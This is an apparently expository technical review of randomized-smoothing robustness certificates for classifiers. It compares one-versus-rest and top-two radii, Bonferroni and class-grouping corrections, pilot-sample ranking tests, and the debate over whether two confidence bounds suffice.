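The merged class must contain every noisy copy that did not vote for A. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) examines systems that discard some copies, for example because the base classifier is unsure about them. Suppose a system discards nine copies out of ten and A gets 90% of the rest. Putting 0.9 into the formula gives a radius of 1.28σ, but the theorem applies to A's share of all copies, which is only 0.09. The released code of AuditVotes, a 2026 defence that discards unconfident votes, makes this substitution. In a test on 128 images, Khilji and colleagues confirmed 12 cases in which the prediction changed inside the claimed radius.

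### What merging gives up

Cohen and colleagues accepted the looser bound on p_B because they observed that votes lost by the top class much more typically all go to one runner-up than spread evenly over the remaining classes. For instance, a classifier might mistake a noisy picture of a cat for a dog but hardly ever for a truck. They give no figures for this pattern. If one rival has all the remaining probability, p_B equals 1 − p_A, so merging the rivals does not loosen the bound. They keep the pilot sample small because they also observed that most votes go to the top class.

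If p_A is 0.6, the one-versus-rest radius is 0.25σ no matter how the rival classes split the remaining 0.4. The top-two radius is also 0.25σ if a single rival has all of the 0.4. If the most likely rival has only 0.1, the top-two radius is 0.77σ, about three times as large. If 999 rivals split the 0.4 evenly, it is 1.80σ.

These figures assume the class probabilities are known. The table also gives the radii estimated from 10,000 votes, with 1,000 classes, α = 0.001 and vote shares equal to the probabilities. The top-two certificate bounds each class's probability at error level α/1,000. All radii are in multiples of σ.

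| p_A and p_B | One-versus-rest, exact | Top-two, exact | One-versus-rest, 10,000 votes | Top-two, 10,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.253 | 0.767 | 0.214 | 0.697 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.253 | 0.253 | 0.214 | 0.193 |

The correction reduces the radius far less than merging would when p_B = 0.1, but when p_B = 0.4 it reduces the radius by 10% and brings no benefit.

Merging also rules out any certificate when p_A is one half or less. If p_A is 0.3 and p_B is 0.05, A is six times as likely as any rival and the exact top-two radius is 0.56σ. With 10,000 votes and 1,000 classes, the corrected top-two certificate still gives 0.48σ, but the one-versus-rest certificate abstains. It requires L to exceed one half, and L lies below A's observed share of the votes, so A needs about 51.6% of 10,000 votes, or 50.5% of 100,000.

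Results from Cohen and colleagues give a rough idea of how many images this affects. Their separate prediction procedure, which gives no radius, compares the top class with the runner-up, so it can return a class with less than half of the votes. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, it returned the correct class for 69% of images, compared with 67% for the certification procedure. Most of the difference probably comes from images on which the correct class leads without a majority, though wrong guesses in the pilot stage and rounding may contribute.

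### Where the two certificates break even

The top-two certificate uses a tighter formula, but computing each class's bound at level α/c loosens its confidence bounds. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how many votes go to rivals other than the runner-up.

Let a be the observed share of votes for A, and g the combined share of all rivals except B. Write z_1 for the bell-curve point at risk level α and z_c for the point at α/c. Compared with the one-versus-rest certificate, the correction lowers the bound on p_A by about (z_c − z_1)√(a(1 − a)/n). It raises the bound on the rival side by about the same amount. Leaving the other rivals out of B's bound lowers that bound by g. When g is small, the slope of Φ⁻¹ is nearly the same on both sides, so the two radii are equal at about

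g = 2(z_c − z_1)√(a(1 − a)/n).

For 1,000 classes and α = 0.001, the factor 2(z_c − z_1) is 3.3. If A gets 80% of 10,000 votes, the formula gives g = 0.013, or 133 votes. The top-two certificate therefore has the larger radius if more than about 133 of the 2,000 rival votes go to classes other than B.

The next table gives the break-even points computed from the Clopper-Pearson bounds themselves. The top-two radius is larger when B gets fewer votes than the third column lists, and the one-versus-rest radius is larger when B gets more.

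| Votes for A | Votes for all rivals | Votes for B at break-even | B's share of rival votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 4,000 | about 3,840 | 96% |
| 8,000 | 2,000 | about 1,870 | 93% |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | about 900 | 90% |
| 9,900 | 100 | about 68 | 68% |
| 9,990 | 10 | about 1 | 10% |

At moderate vote shares, merging is the better choice only if the pattern that Cohen and colleagues observed holds quite strictly. With 8,000 votes for A, merging gives the smaller radius if as few as one in fourteen rival votes goes to a third class. The requirement weakens as the vote approaches unanimity, and above 9,990 votes for A, merging gives the larger radius however the other votes are spread. These inputs have the largest radii, about 2.8σ or more. The calculation agrees with the experiments of Jia and colleagues, in which SimuEM did better at small radii and BinoCP at large ones.

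The break-even point also depends on the number of votes, because g shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If A has 80% of the votes, the two certificates break even when B has about 79% of the rival votes at 1,000 votes, and about 98% at 100,000. More sampling therefore favours the top-two certificate. Having fewer classes also favours it, because the factor 3.3 falls to about 1.3 with ten classes instead of 1,000.

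Merging needlessly can lose more certified radius than using the top-two certificate needlessly. At 10,000 votes and 1,000 classes, needlessly using the top-two certificate reduces the radius by 0.02σ in the example with p_A = 0.6, and by about 0.2σ when the vote is unanimous. Needlessly merging reduces it by 0.48σ when p_B is 0.1, and can leave no certificate when A has no majority.

### A free cap on the runner-up

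A top-two certificate has a lower bound L on p_A, so no rival class can have probability above 1 − L. This cap adds no risk of error, because it is wrong only if L is wrong. The certificate can therefore use the smaller of 1 − L and the separate upper bound on p_B. Cohen and colleagues point out that if L and the upper bound on p_B add up to more than 1, replacing the latter with 1 − L always gives a larger radius.

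Jia and colleagues' algorithm caps the runner-up's upper bound at 1 − L, but for ordinary predictions the cap never changes the result of SimuEM. SimuEM computes every bound at the same risk level, α/c, and a Clopper-Pearson upper bound grows with the number of votes. The runner-up has at most as many votes as all rivals combined, so its upper bound is at most theirs, which is exactly 1 − L.

The cap matters for top-k predictions, where the certificate adds up the bounds of several rivals, each with its own safety margin. Suppose A gets 80% of 10,000 votes and the next three classes get 7%, 7% and 6%. With 1,000 classes, the three upper bounds add up to 0.238, which is above the cap of 0.220.

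For BinoCP the cap is essential when k is above 1. Each rival has the upper bound 1 − L, so the sum over three rivals would exceed 1 whenever L is below two thirds. With the cap, the equation for the top-k radius has the simple solution

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(L) − Φ⁻¹(1/(k + 1))).

For a top-k certificate, the label needs a probability above 1/(k + 1) instead of one half, because k rivals can all overtake it only if its probability is at most 1/(k + 1). For k = 3 and a lower bound of L = 0.4 on the label's probability, the certified radius is 0.42σ.

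The cap does not tighten L, the bound on class A. SimuEM computes L at risk level α/c, so even when B has all the rival votes, the SimuEM radius is smaller than the one-versus-rest radius at the full α (0.193σ versus 0.214σ in the first table). Computing both certificates at the full α and returning the larger radius would not be valid, because an error in either could make the result wrong and the total risk could approach 2α.

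Khilji and colleagues reduce this loss by giving class A a fixed share of the risk that does not depend on c. Their algorithm divides the permitted risk into three equal parts:

1. One third goes to the lower bound on the probability of A.
2. One third goes to a lower bound on the combined probability of A and the discarded copies. Subtracting this bound from 1 gives an upper bound on all rivals merged together.
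3. One third goes to separate upper bounds on the rivals, divided equally among the c − 1 of them.

The algorithm then puts the smaller upper bound into the top-two formula. Khilji and colleagues note that neither the merged bound nor the separate bounds always give the larger radius, because they divide the risk differently. On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracies of the merged, separate and combined versions differed by less than one percentage point at each of three radii.

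If the system discards nothing, the first two bounds are identical, so α needs to be split only into two halves. With half of α for class A and the other half for 999 rivals, the example with p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.4 gives a radius of 0.212σ, only 1% below the one-versus-rest radius. With p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.705σ, slightly more than the 0.697σ from an equal division over all classes. Such a certificate therefore has only a slightly smaller radius when one rival has all the remaining votes, and it keeps the advantage of separate bounds when the votes are spread out.

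### Which form recent papers use

Papers from 2025 and 2026 use both forms, but this report covers too few procedures to show which is more common. Lin and colleagues call replacing p_B with 1 − p_A "a standard simplification" and cite Cohen and colleagues and three papers from 2020 to 2022. Their own method computes the lower bound on p_A at half of the permitted risk, although a single one-sided bound could use all of it.

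*RRISE* also uses the one-versus-rest formula, both for its sampling baseline and for its trained network. The network predicts the top-class probability, and a calibration step determines how much to subtract from that prediction to get a lower bound. If the lower bound is above one half, the network's predicted class must be the smoothed classifier's top class, up to the permitted risk, so no information about the rivals is needed to confirm the prediction. The AuditVotes code also uses the one-versus-rest formula, but with the wrong vote share.

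Delattre and colleagues and Liang, both from 2025, instead bound the classes separately, and Khilji and colleagues combine separate bounds with a merged one. Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, add noise to the model's weights as well as to the input and derive a different radius,

R = σ√(−2 ln(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²)).

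This formula contains both probabilities, but they need not be bounded separately, since one could substitute 1 − p_A for p_B here as well.

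## Grouping classes after a pilot sample

With 1,000 classes, separate bounds use most of the permitted risk α on rivals that hardly ever get a vote. Merging all the rivals avoids this, but gives no certificate when the top class has less than half of the votes. As a compromise, the class partitioning method (CPM) of Delattre and colleagues uses a pilot sample to pick the strongest rivals, keeps those separate, and merges the rest into a single group. It then divides α by the number of groups instead of the number of classes.

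### The algorithm

Delattre and colleagues use 100 pilot votes, 10,000 estimation votes and α = 0.001. Their algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw the pilot sample and count the votes for each of the c classes.
2. Name the class with the most votes A and the class with the second most B.
3. Put the other c − 2 classes into one group, M.
4. While M as a whole has more pilot votes than B, take the class with the most votes out of M and make it a group of its own.
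5. Keep the resulting groups, and draw a fresh estimation sample.
6. Count the new votes for each group. The count for M is the sum over all its classes.
7. Let c* be the number of groups, including A, B and M.
8. At risk level α/c*, compute a lower bound on the probability of A and an upper bound on the total probability of every other group.
9. Put the lower bound and the largest of the upper bounds into the top-two formula.

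The printed algorithm ends with this radius, which is negative if the largest upper bound exceeds the lower bound on A. A program must therefore also abstain unless the radius is positive.

There are always at least three groups. With 100 pilot votes there are at most 100, however many classes the classifier has, because only a class with a pilot vote can leave M. In the ImageNet experiments of Delattre and colleagues, c* was typically between 3 and 5. They reject dividing α by only 2 here too.

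CPM needs no more votes than the standard procedure, which also draws a pilot sample.

### Why the certificate is valid

The proof has two steps, the first of which limits the probability that any group's bound fails. The pilot sample fixes the groups and their number c*. The fresh votes are independent of the pilot votes, and each falls into a given group with probability equal to the sum of the probabilities of the group's classes. The count for each group is therefore binomial, so its Clopper-Pearson bound fails with probability at most α/c*. By the union bound, the probability that any of the c* bounds fails is at most α. This is true for every possible pilot result, so it is also true overall, even though c* varies between pilot samples.

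The second step goes from groups to classes. Every class except A belongs to exactly one of the other groups. For a class i in a group G with upper bound u_G,

p_i ≤ total probability of G ≤ u_G ≤ largest upper bound.

The largest upper bound is therefore at least as large as the probability of every rival, including those inside M. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues requires only such an upper bound and a lower bound on the probability of A that is at least as large.

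Neither step assumes that the pilot sample accurately estimated the class probabilities. If A is the wrong class, the true top class is in one of the other groups. When all the bounds hold, that group's upper bound is larger than the lower bound on A, so the procedure abstains. The groups could even be random, as long as they do not depend on the estimation votes.

Using the same votes for grouping and estimation would invalidate the proof. Adding the 100 pilot votes to the 10,000 estimation votes would narrow the bounds very little, and the group counts would no longer be binomial. Regrouping the classes after seeing the estimation counts would also make the group counts non-binomial.

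### An example with 1,000 classes

Suppose the pilot sample gives 46 votes to one class, 20 to a second, 12 to a third, 8 to a fourth, and one each to fourteen others. The remaining 982 classes get none. M starts with 12 + 8 + 14 = 34 votes, more than the runner-up's 20, so the class with 12 votes moves to its own group. M then has 22 votes, still more than 20, so the class with 8 votes also moves to its own group. This leaves M with 14 votes, and the loop stops. There are now five groups, so each bound has a risk level of 0.001/5 = 0.0002.

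If the 10,000 estimation votes split in the same proportions, the Clopper-Pearson bounds are:

| Group | Pilot votes | Estimation votes | Bound on probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46 | 4,600 | at least 0.442 |
| B | 20 | 2,000 | at most 0.214 |
| Third class | 12 | 1,200 | at most 0.132 |
| Fourth class | 8 | 800 | at most 0.090 |
| M (996 classes) | 14 | 1,400 | at most 0.153 |

The largest upper bound belongs to B, so the radius is

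(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(0.442) − Φ⁻¹(0.214)) = 0.323σ.

Dividing α by 1,000 instead gives bounds of 0.436 and 0.220 and a radius of 0.307σ, while the one-versus-rest certificate abstains. If the probabilities were known to be 0.46 and 0.20, the radius would be 0.371σ, so CPM recovers about a quarter of the radius that the full correction loses to sampling. The normal approximation gives 0.324σ for CPM and 0.308σ for the full correction, so using exact bounds hardly changes the comparison.

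With ten classes instead of 1,000, the full correction would give a radius of 0.321σ, and reducing the divisor from ten to five would increase it by less than 1%.

The exact figures depend on one-sided bounds. Cohen and colleagues compute theirs with a library function that returns a two-sided interval and splits the risk equally between its ends, so they pass it twice the risk level. *First-Crossing Reduction and Inference for No-Rescue Effects under Deterministic Rescue* (2026), a statistics paper on a different problem, also splits each interval's risk between its two ends. CPM needs only one end for each group, so a program should pass the library function 2α/c*. Passing α/c* would still be valid, but it would reduce the radius in the example from 0.323σ to 0.321σ.

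The next table compares the three certificates for several possible vote splits, again with 10,000 votes, 1,000 classes and α = 0.001. The pilot sample is assumed to have the same proportions as the estimation sample. The radii are in multiples of σ.

| Vote split | One-versus-rest | α/1,000 for each class | CPM | c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All votes for A | 3.20 | 2.99 | 3.16 | 3 |
| 60% for A, 40% for B | 0.214 | 0.193 | 0.210 | 3 |
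| 46%, 20%, 12%, 8%, and 14% for many others | abstains | 0.307 | 0.323 | 5 |
| 45%, 40%, and 15% for many others | abstains | 0.004 | 0.021 | 3 |

In the first two rows, CPM comes close to the one-versus-rest certificate because it is nearly the same procedure at a risk level of α/3. The last row is the earlier example of a small gap between the top two classes, where the full correction left almost no radius. CPM makes the radius about five times as large, but still only 0.021σ.

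### When the pilot misjudges the classes

These figures are for a pilot sample that happens to match the true proportions. Cohen and colleagues chose 100 votes for the easier task of identifying the top class, which usually dominates the vote. CPM also uses those votes to compare the rivals with each other, and each rival may have only a few.

In the last row of the table, the top class among 100 pilot votes is wrong about 29% of the time, and CPM then abstains. With 1,000 pilot votes, it is wrong about 4% of the time.

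Even if the pilot sample gives the right top class, it can leave too much probability in M. Suppose the third row of the table gives the true probabilities, with the last 14% spread thinly over 996 classes. After the third class has left M, the fourth class and the 996 small ones have a combined probability of 0.22, slightly more than B's 0.20, so the fourth class should leave too. But 100 votes are too few to reliably distinguish 22% from 20%. In about 40% of pilot samples, the loop stops one step early with four groups, usually with the fourth class still in M.

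M then gets about 2,200 of the 10,000 estimation votes, and its upper bound, 0.235, replaces B's. The certificate treats M as a single rival with that probability, although no class in M has a probability above 0.08. The radius falls to 0.290σ, below the 0.307σ from dividing α by 1,000. In the roughly 3% of pilot samples where the loop never runs, M has a true probability of 0.34 and the radius is only 0.11σ.

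CPM's radius for this input averages about 0.30σ over pilot samples, slightly below the full correction's. The 0.323σ in the worked example is CPM's radius with a good grouping, which it finds a little more than half of the time for this input.

With a larger pilot sample of 1,000 votes, the loop stops early about 17% of the time, and the average radius rises to about 0.317σ. The extra 900 votes increase the total by 9%. If the fully corrected certificate used them as estimation votes instead, its radius would grow only from 0.307σ to 0.309σ.

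### Many rivals of similar size

CPM can do much worse when many rivals have similar probabilities. Suppose A has a probability of 0.4 and ten rivals have 0.06 each. A typical pilot sample might give A 40 votes and the rivals 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2. The loop removes six classes from M and stops when the three with the fewest votes are left, because their total of 9 is below the runner-up's 10. This leaves nine groups.

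The three classes in M got 9% of the pilot votes, but their true combined probability is 0.18. The loop removes the classes that did well in the pilot, so those left in M tend to be ones that got fewer votes than expected, and the pilot tends to underestimate M's probability. In the estimation sample, M gets about 1,800 votes and each separate rival about 600. The radius is 0.280σ, compared with 0.574σ from dividing α by 1,000. If the class probabilities were known, it would be 0.651σ.

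In this example and the previous one, the loss comes from having too few groups. An extra group reduces the radius very little, because the bounds depend on the logarithm of c*. In the worked example, a sixth group would reduce the radius by less than 0.001σ, whereas leaving the fourth class in M reduces it by 0.033σ. CPM's stopping rule gives equal weight to making too many groups and making too few, since it stops as soon as M has no more pilot votes than B.

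The proof allows any grouping that uses only the pilot votes, so a rule could separate more classes. For example, always separating the ten rivals with the most pilot votes gives twelve groups. In the worked example, the radius would then be about 0.320σ for nearly every pilot sample. With ten rivals at 0.06, each would usually get its own group, and the radius would be 0.589σ, slightly more than with the full correction.

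But no fixed number of separate classes is enough for every input. Suppose A has a probability of 0.3 and 70 rivals have 0.01 each. About 26 of them get no votes in a pilot sample of 100, so CPM's loop cannot distinguish them from classes that the base classifier never predicts. They stay in M with a few others, and their combined probability is about the same as A's, so CPM usually abstains even though it forms about 42 groups. Separating only ten rivals would leave 60 in M, with twice the probability of A. Dividing α by 1,000 gives a radius of about 0.78σ for the same input, because this method does not add up the rivals' probabilities.

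## Testing for a single runner-up class

CPM puts each rival class either on its own or in the merged group M, and its radius shrinks when M holds too much probability. In *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, Däubener, Maag and colleagues (2024) leave most rivals out of the calculation. They use the pilot sample to test which class is the runner-up. If the result is clear, they only have to bound the top class and that one rival on the estimation sample, so they divide α by two, however many classes there are.

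Their main subject is a classifier that can also answer "uncertain", but the sampling procedure works for an ordinary classifier too:

1. Draw a pilot sample of 1,000 votes. Call the three classes with the most votes A, B and C.
2. Test at risk level α whether A's lead over B is too large to be chance. If it is not, abstain.
3. Test B's lead over C in the same way.
4. Draw a fresh estimation sample, 100,000 votes by default.
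5. If B passed its test, compute a lower bound on p_A and an upper bound on p_B, each at level α/2, and put them into the top-two formula.
6. If B did not pass, use the one-versus-rest certificate at the full α.

### Comparing first place with second

The test comes from Hung and Fithian (2016), in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*. Suppose A and B are equally likely. Each vote for one of the two is then like the toss of a fair coin, so A's count follows a binomial distribution with n_A + n_B tosses. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction:

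p = 2 × P(X ≥ n_A), where X ~ Binomial(n_A + n_B, 1/2).

The test confirms A as the top class if p is at most α. The formula does not use the number of other classes or their votes.

Hung and Fithian illustrate the test with a 2016 poll of 890 Iowa Republicans, in which about 276 named Donald Trump and 214 Ted Cruz. If the two were tied, each would get 245 of these 490 votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 11. A split at least as uneven as 276 to 214 would then have a probability of 0.006. This confirms Trump's lead at the 0.05 level common in social science, but not at the 0.001 level usual in smoothing, which would require at least 282 votes to 208.

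The test has to compare the top class with the runner-up, not with an average class. Uhls and Greenfield (2012) asked 20 schoolchildren which of seven values they most hoped to embody as adults. Eight chose fame and five chose benevolence. Testing whether fame's probability exceeded 1/7 gave a p-value of 0.006, but Hung and Fithian point out that comparing eight votes with five gives 0.58.

### Why picking the leader after the count needs no further penalty

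A false confirmation requires that some class j other than the true top class t leads and that its lead passes the test. With 1,000 classes, many could take the lead by luck, but this alone does not show that a correction for all of them is needed, because the lead must also pass the test.

Suppose j does lead, and that j and t are equally likely. Among all possible splits of their combined votes, a lead for j large enough to pass has a probability of at most α/2, because the two-sided test reserves the other half of α for large leads by t. Knowing that j is ahead rules out the half of the splits in which t is ahead, which doubles the probability to at most α. If j is less likely than t, the probability is lower still. Therefore

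P(false confirmation) ≤ sum over j ≠ t of α × P(j leads) ≤ α.

The last step holds because only one class can lead in any sample, so the probabilities of leading add up to at most 1. The Bonferroni correction instead adds the full risk of a false bound for every class, because the bounds for different classes can fail in different samples, whether or not those classes lead.

The test compares j with the observed runner-up, which may not be t, so the argument needs one more step. Hung and Fithian prove that, of all the comparisons between the leader and another class, the one with the runner-up has the largest p-value. If that comparison passes, so does the one with t, whichever class t is. The proof uses the fact that a set of votes can arrive in more orders when it is spread more evenly over the classes.

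An older test by Gupta and Nagel (1967) requires the top class to lead by a margin that depends only on the number of votes and classes. Hung and Fithian compare it with their own test for 50 votes, when one class has a probability of 30% and nine others share the rest equally. Their test confirms the top class about 30% of the time, and the older one about 10%.

They also suggest that, with c classes, one could multiply α by c/(c − 1). *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (Sood, 2024) shows that this is wrong if the leader has to be strictly better than the others. When two classes are exactly tied and the rest have probability zero, every confirmation is false, and the test at level α already produces one with probability α. The higher level is valid only for the weaker claim that the leader is at least as good as the others. For 1,000 classes the factor is 1.001, so the change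 is negligible, and the smoothing procedures use plain α anyway.

### The same test in prediction

Cohen and colleagues base their prediction procedure on this test. The procedure returns the leader if the p-value is at most α and abstains otherwise. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 votes per image, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Their separate certification procedure does not use the test.

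One can continue down the ranking, comparing second place with third, third with fourth and so on, until a comparison fails. Hung and Fithian prove that the probability of confirming any wrong rank is at most α, even though each comparison uses the full α. An error requires the test to pass at the first wrong rank, so later comparisons add no risk. *Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm* (2025) describes the same procedure for ranking algorithms by how often each performs best. It calls the procedure exact, but Hung and Fithian claim exactness only for the first comparison and describe the full sequence as conservative.

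Jia and colleagues apply the sequence to top-k prediction. They test each of the first k classes against the next one and abstain at the first failure. This is stricter than the task requires, because a top-k prediction is an unordered set. If three classes have 30% of the votes each, the top three are clear, but the procedure abstains because it cannot separate first place from second.

### Does the total risk stay within α?

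Däubener and colleagues state that a returned radius is valid with probability at least 1 − α. Their proof adds up the risks of the two bounds, α/2 each, and leaves out the ranking tests. Yet they also state that these tests can name a wrong winner or runner-up with probability up to α. If C is the true runner-up, both bounds can hold while p_C lies above the upper bound on p_B, and the radius may be too large. Counting all three risks gives

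P(invalid radius) ≤ α + α/2 + α/2 = 2α,

which is 0.002 at their settings. The published argument therefore guarantees 2α, not α.

The actual risk is probably well below 2α. The pilot test is most likely to choose the wrong runner-up when two classes have nearly equal probabilities, and then the upper bound for one usually covers the other too. Suppose p_B is 0.100. With 100,000 votes, its upper bound is typically about 0.103, which also covers C if p_C is no larger than that. At p_C = 0.103, the pilot test would wrongly confirm B over C with a probability of about 0.0002, and at p_C = 0.11 the probability is well below 0.0001. But this is one example, and a certificate needs a proof for all class probabilities.

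Splitting the risk differently would repair the proof. The ranking tests could run at α/2, leaving α/2 for the estimation sample. If that sample is used for two bounds, each would get α/4, and in the fallback the single bound would get the full α/2. This would weaken the certificate only slightly, as the example below shows.

Däubener and colleagues describe the binomial test in their pseudocode as one-sided, although they say their functions are identical to those of Cohen and colleagues, who use a two-sided test. If two classes were tied, a one-sided test at level α would confirm one of them with probability 2α. Sood proves that a one-sided test is enough to show that the leader of two Gaussian samples is at least as good as the other, and an upper bound on the runner-up requires only this. With many classes, however, the test can hardly be relaxed.

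The other detail is a switch to the one-versus-rest certificate, at the full α, if the two bounds add up to more than 1. Choosing a certificate after seeing the estimation votes could add risk, but the switch never happens, because both bounds use the same risk level, as in SimuEM.

### What the test gains and loses

In the earlier example with 1,000 classes, the four strongest have probabilities of 46%, 20%, 12% and 8%. If 1,000 pilot votes match these proportions, B leads C by 200 to 120, with a p-value of about 0.00001. With 100 pilot votes, the lead is 20 to 12 and the p-value is 0.22. Even A's lead over B, 46 to 20, would not be significant at the 0.001 level, so the usual pilot sample is too small for this procedure.

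When the test confirms B, 10,000 estimation votes give a radius of 0.326σ, which would be 0.324σ with the repaired split of the risk. CPM gives 0.323σ with a good grouping, and dividing α by 1,000 gives 0.307σ. But a pilot sample of 1,000 votes confirms B only about 88% of the time, or 83% with the repaired split. Otherwise the procedure falls back to the one-versus-rest certificate, which abstains because A has no majority. If an abstention counts as zero, the average radius is about 0.29σ, less than the 0.307σ that the full correction gives every time.

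The fallback performs even worse when no rival stands out. If A has a probability of 0.4 and ten rivals have 0.06 each, the test almost never confirms a runner-up, so the procedure almost always abstains, while dividing α by 1,000 gives a certified radius of 0.574σ. Bounding the probability of whichever rival gets the most estimation votes would avoid the ranking test, but it requires a different proof.

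Testing the winner also removes some certificates that the standard procedure would give. Suppose only two classes get votes, with probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48. A test on a pilot sample of 1,000 votes confirms the top class only about 2% of the time. With the same pilot sample, the standard procedure would pick the top class about 90% of the time and then use 100,000 votes to certify a radius of about 0.04σ.

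Däubener and colleagues tested their procedure on every tenth CIFAR-10 test image and every fiftieth ImageNet one, using existing models and α = 0.001. They used 100,000 estimation votes, except for one large ImageNet model, where they used 10,000 to save computing time. They raised the pilot sample from 100 to 1,000 votes so that the test would confirm a runner-up in around 30% of cases. In the rest, the procedure used the one-versus-rest certificate or abstained, but they do not report how often each happened.

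Part of the reason is that many inputs get hardly any votes for classes other than A. On average across the models, only about half of the ImageNet images got votes for more than one class among 1,000 noisy copies. Even when C has no votes, B needs at least 11 to pass at the 0.001 level, so the test cannot confirm a runner-up if A gets more than 989 of the 1,000 votes.

Däubener and colleagues plot certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the runner-up test and the one-versus-rest certificate, and report "minor improvements" from the test for all the models, without giving figures. They attribute the gains to inputs whose votes spread over several classes and to inputs on which the top class has less than half of the votes. On this basis they recommend the procedure to practitioners. The increase of up to 20.93% in their abstract comes instead from letting the classifier return "uncertain", and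 the baseline radius in that comparison already uses the runner-up test.

The experiment also does not measure how much pruning increases the radius compared with dividing α by the number of classes, because the baseline has only one bound. At 100,000 votes the increase cannot be large. For the input with probabilities of 46%, 20%, 12% and 8%, a confirmed runner-up gives a radius of 0.357σ, and the full correction for 1,000 classes gives 0.350σ.

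## Whether two bounds suffice for any number of classes

The ranking test of Däubener and colleagues uses votes to establish which rival is the true runner-up, and often fails to certify as a result. Voráček argues that certification does not require this, and that it is enough to bound whichever rival gets the most votes, at half of the permitted risk α, however many classes there are. Delattre and colleagues call this allocation of the risk flawed and insist on dividing α by the number of classes, c. If Voráček is right, ordinary certificates need neither the correction over classes nor the grouping and pruning that reduce its effect.

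### The argument for dividing by two

Voráček makes the argument briefly in an appendix. If the most-voted rival is not the true runner-up, it still has at least as many votes. Its one-sided interval, from 0 to the upper bound, is therefore at least as wide as the true runner-up's, so the estimate remains correct.

The appendix leaves open which votes pick the top class. Suppose a pilot sample does, as in the standard procedure, and call its choice A. On the fresh estimation sample, compute a lower bound L on p_A and an upper bound for every rival, each at risk level α/2. Write U_i for the upper bound on rival i. Let r be the rival with the highest true probability and b the rival with the most estimation votes. The proof then runs as follows:

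1. The class r depends only on A and the true probabilities. Nobody knows which class it is, but the estimation votes have no influence on it. Its vote count is binomial, so U_r is below p_r with probability at most α/2.
2. Class b has at least as many votes as r, and a Clopper-Pearson upper bound grows with the number of votes. Therefore U_b ≥ U_r.
3. U_b can be below p_r only if U_r is too, which has probability at most α/2.
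4. L is above p_A with probability at most α/2.
5. By the union bound, neither failure occurs with probability at least 1 − α. In that case every rival has a probability of at most p_r ≤ U_b, and the top-two formula gives a valid radius.

None of these steps involves the number of classes. If several rivals share the highest probability, r can be any one of them. If the pilot sample picked the wrong class, p_A is at most p_r, so when both bounds hold, L is no larger than U_b and the procedure abstains.

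The earlier example of two close rivals, with true probabilities of 6.0% and 5.9%, illustrates step 2. Suppose the true runner-up gets 5,930 of 100,000 votes and the other rival gets 5,970. At α = 0.001, their upper bounds are 0.0618 and 0.0622. The certificate uses 0.0622, which is further above the true 0.060 than the runner-up's own bound. Mistaking the runner-up therefore reduces the certified radius slightly but does not increase the risk of a false certificate.

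A certificate need not reserve some risk for each rival, even though different noise could have put any of them in the lead. Another rival's lead can only raise the largest upper bound, so that bound can be too low only if the true runner-up had unusually few votes, which is the same event whichever rival leads. The argument is an intersection-union test, in which one may test each member of a group at the full risk level to show that every member lies below some value.

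The proof uses no property of Gaussian noise. Voráček writes the radius as a general function that increases with p_A and decreases with p_B, so any certificate with such a radius can use the two bounds, including certificates for graphs and other binary data. The risk can be split unevenly between the bounds, as long as the two shares add up to α.

Voráček updates the bounds as votes arrive, using confidence sequences that keep the lowest upper bound found so far for each class, and suggests following only the second most observed class. With these running bounds, however, a class with more votes than another can have a lower bound. Suppose that after 1,000 votes rival b has 40 and rival r has 60, and after 2,000 they have 101 and 100. If each look uses a risk level of 0.0005, b's lowest bound so far is about 6.5%, from the first look, and r's is about 6.8%, from the second, even though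 b has more votes. Taking the largest running bound over all rivals restores the proof, because r is one of them.

### What a counterexample could refute

Delattre and colleagues write that the allocation "breaks the Bonferroni correction by assuming dependence between variables", and make the same criticism of an earlier paper by Voráček and Hein. The proof above needs no assumption about dependence, because it only applies the union bound to two events.

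As evidence, Delattre and colleagues offer a counterexample with a simple multinomial distribution. Their appendix describes code that computes the probability of an event, with and without the correction, and compares it with 1 − α. They do not say which event, and two searches did not find the code. Their description fits the event that all the confidence intervals hold at once, since they warn about "simultaneous inferences about multiple parameters". The faulty version they describe also gives every interval all of α, not α/2. Delattre's doctoral thesis, *On the Stability of Neural Networks in Deep Learning* (2025), also has an appendix on a counterexample for the Bonferroni correction.

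Dividing by two is wrong for that event. With 1,000 classes of probability 0.001 each, 10,000 votes and α = 0.001, the risk level per bound is 0.0005. A class's upper bound is then false if the class gets at most one vote, which has a probability of 0.000497. At least one of the 1,000 bounds is false in about 39% of samples. At a risk level of α/1,000, none of them can be false, because even a class with no votes has an upper bound of 0.00138.

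The certificate requires less than this because it uses only the largest upper bound, so a bound that is too low for some other class does no harm. In the same example, the most-voted class typically gets about 21 votes, and its upper bound is about 0.004, four times the true probability. The largest upper bound could fall below the true probability only if no rival got more than one vote. The 999 rivals would then have at most 999 votes in total, leaving at least 9,001 for the remaining class, whose expected count is ten.

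The disagreement is therefore about which statements have to be true. The theorem that Delattre and colleagues cite controls the family-wise error rate, which here is the probability that at least one of the c intervals is wrong. Someone who publishes an interval for every class and wants all of them to be right needs this control. A radius depends on only two statements, that p_A is at least L and that no rival exceeds the largest upper bound. Delattre and colleagues' own proof that the radius is conservative also compares just two probabilities with their bounds.

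The proof covers every multinomial distribution, so the code cannot show that the two-bound certificate fails too often when separate votes pick the top class, no matter which event the code tests.

### Choosing the top class from the same votes

The proof does not cover a top class picked from the estimation votes, which is how Delattre and colleagues pick it in their version with α/c. Selection by vote count favours high counts and thus high bounds. This is harmless for an upper bound, but a class that leads by luck has a lower bound that is too high.

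In the example with two votes and ten equally likely classes, setting α = 0.05 gives each of the two bounds a risk level of 0.025. When the votes agree, the lower bound is √0.025, or about 0.158, which exceeds the true probability of 0.1. The votes agree 10% of the time, so the lower bound on the selected class is false four times as often as permitted.

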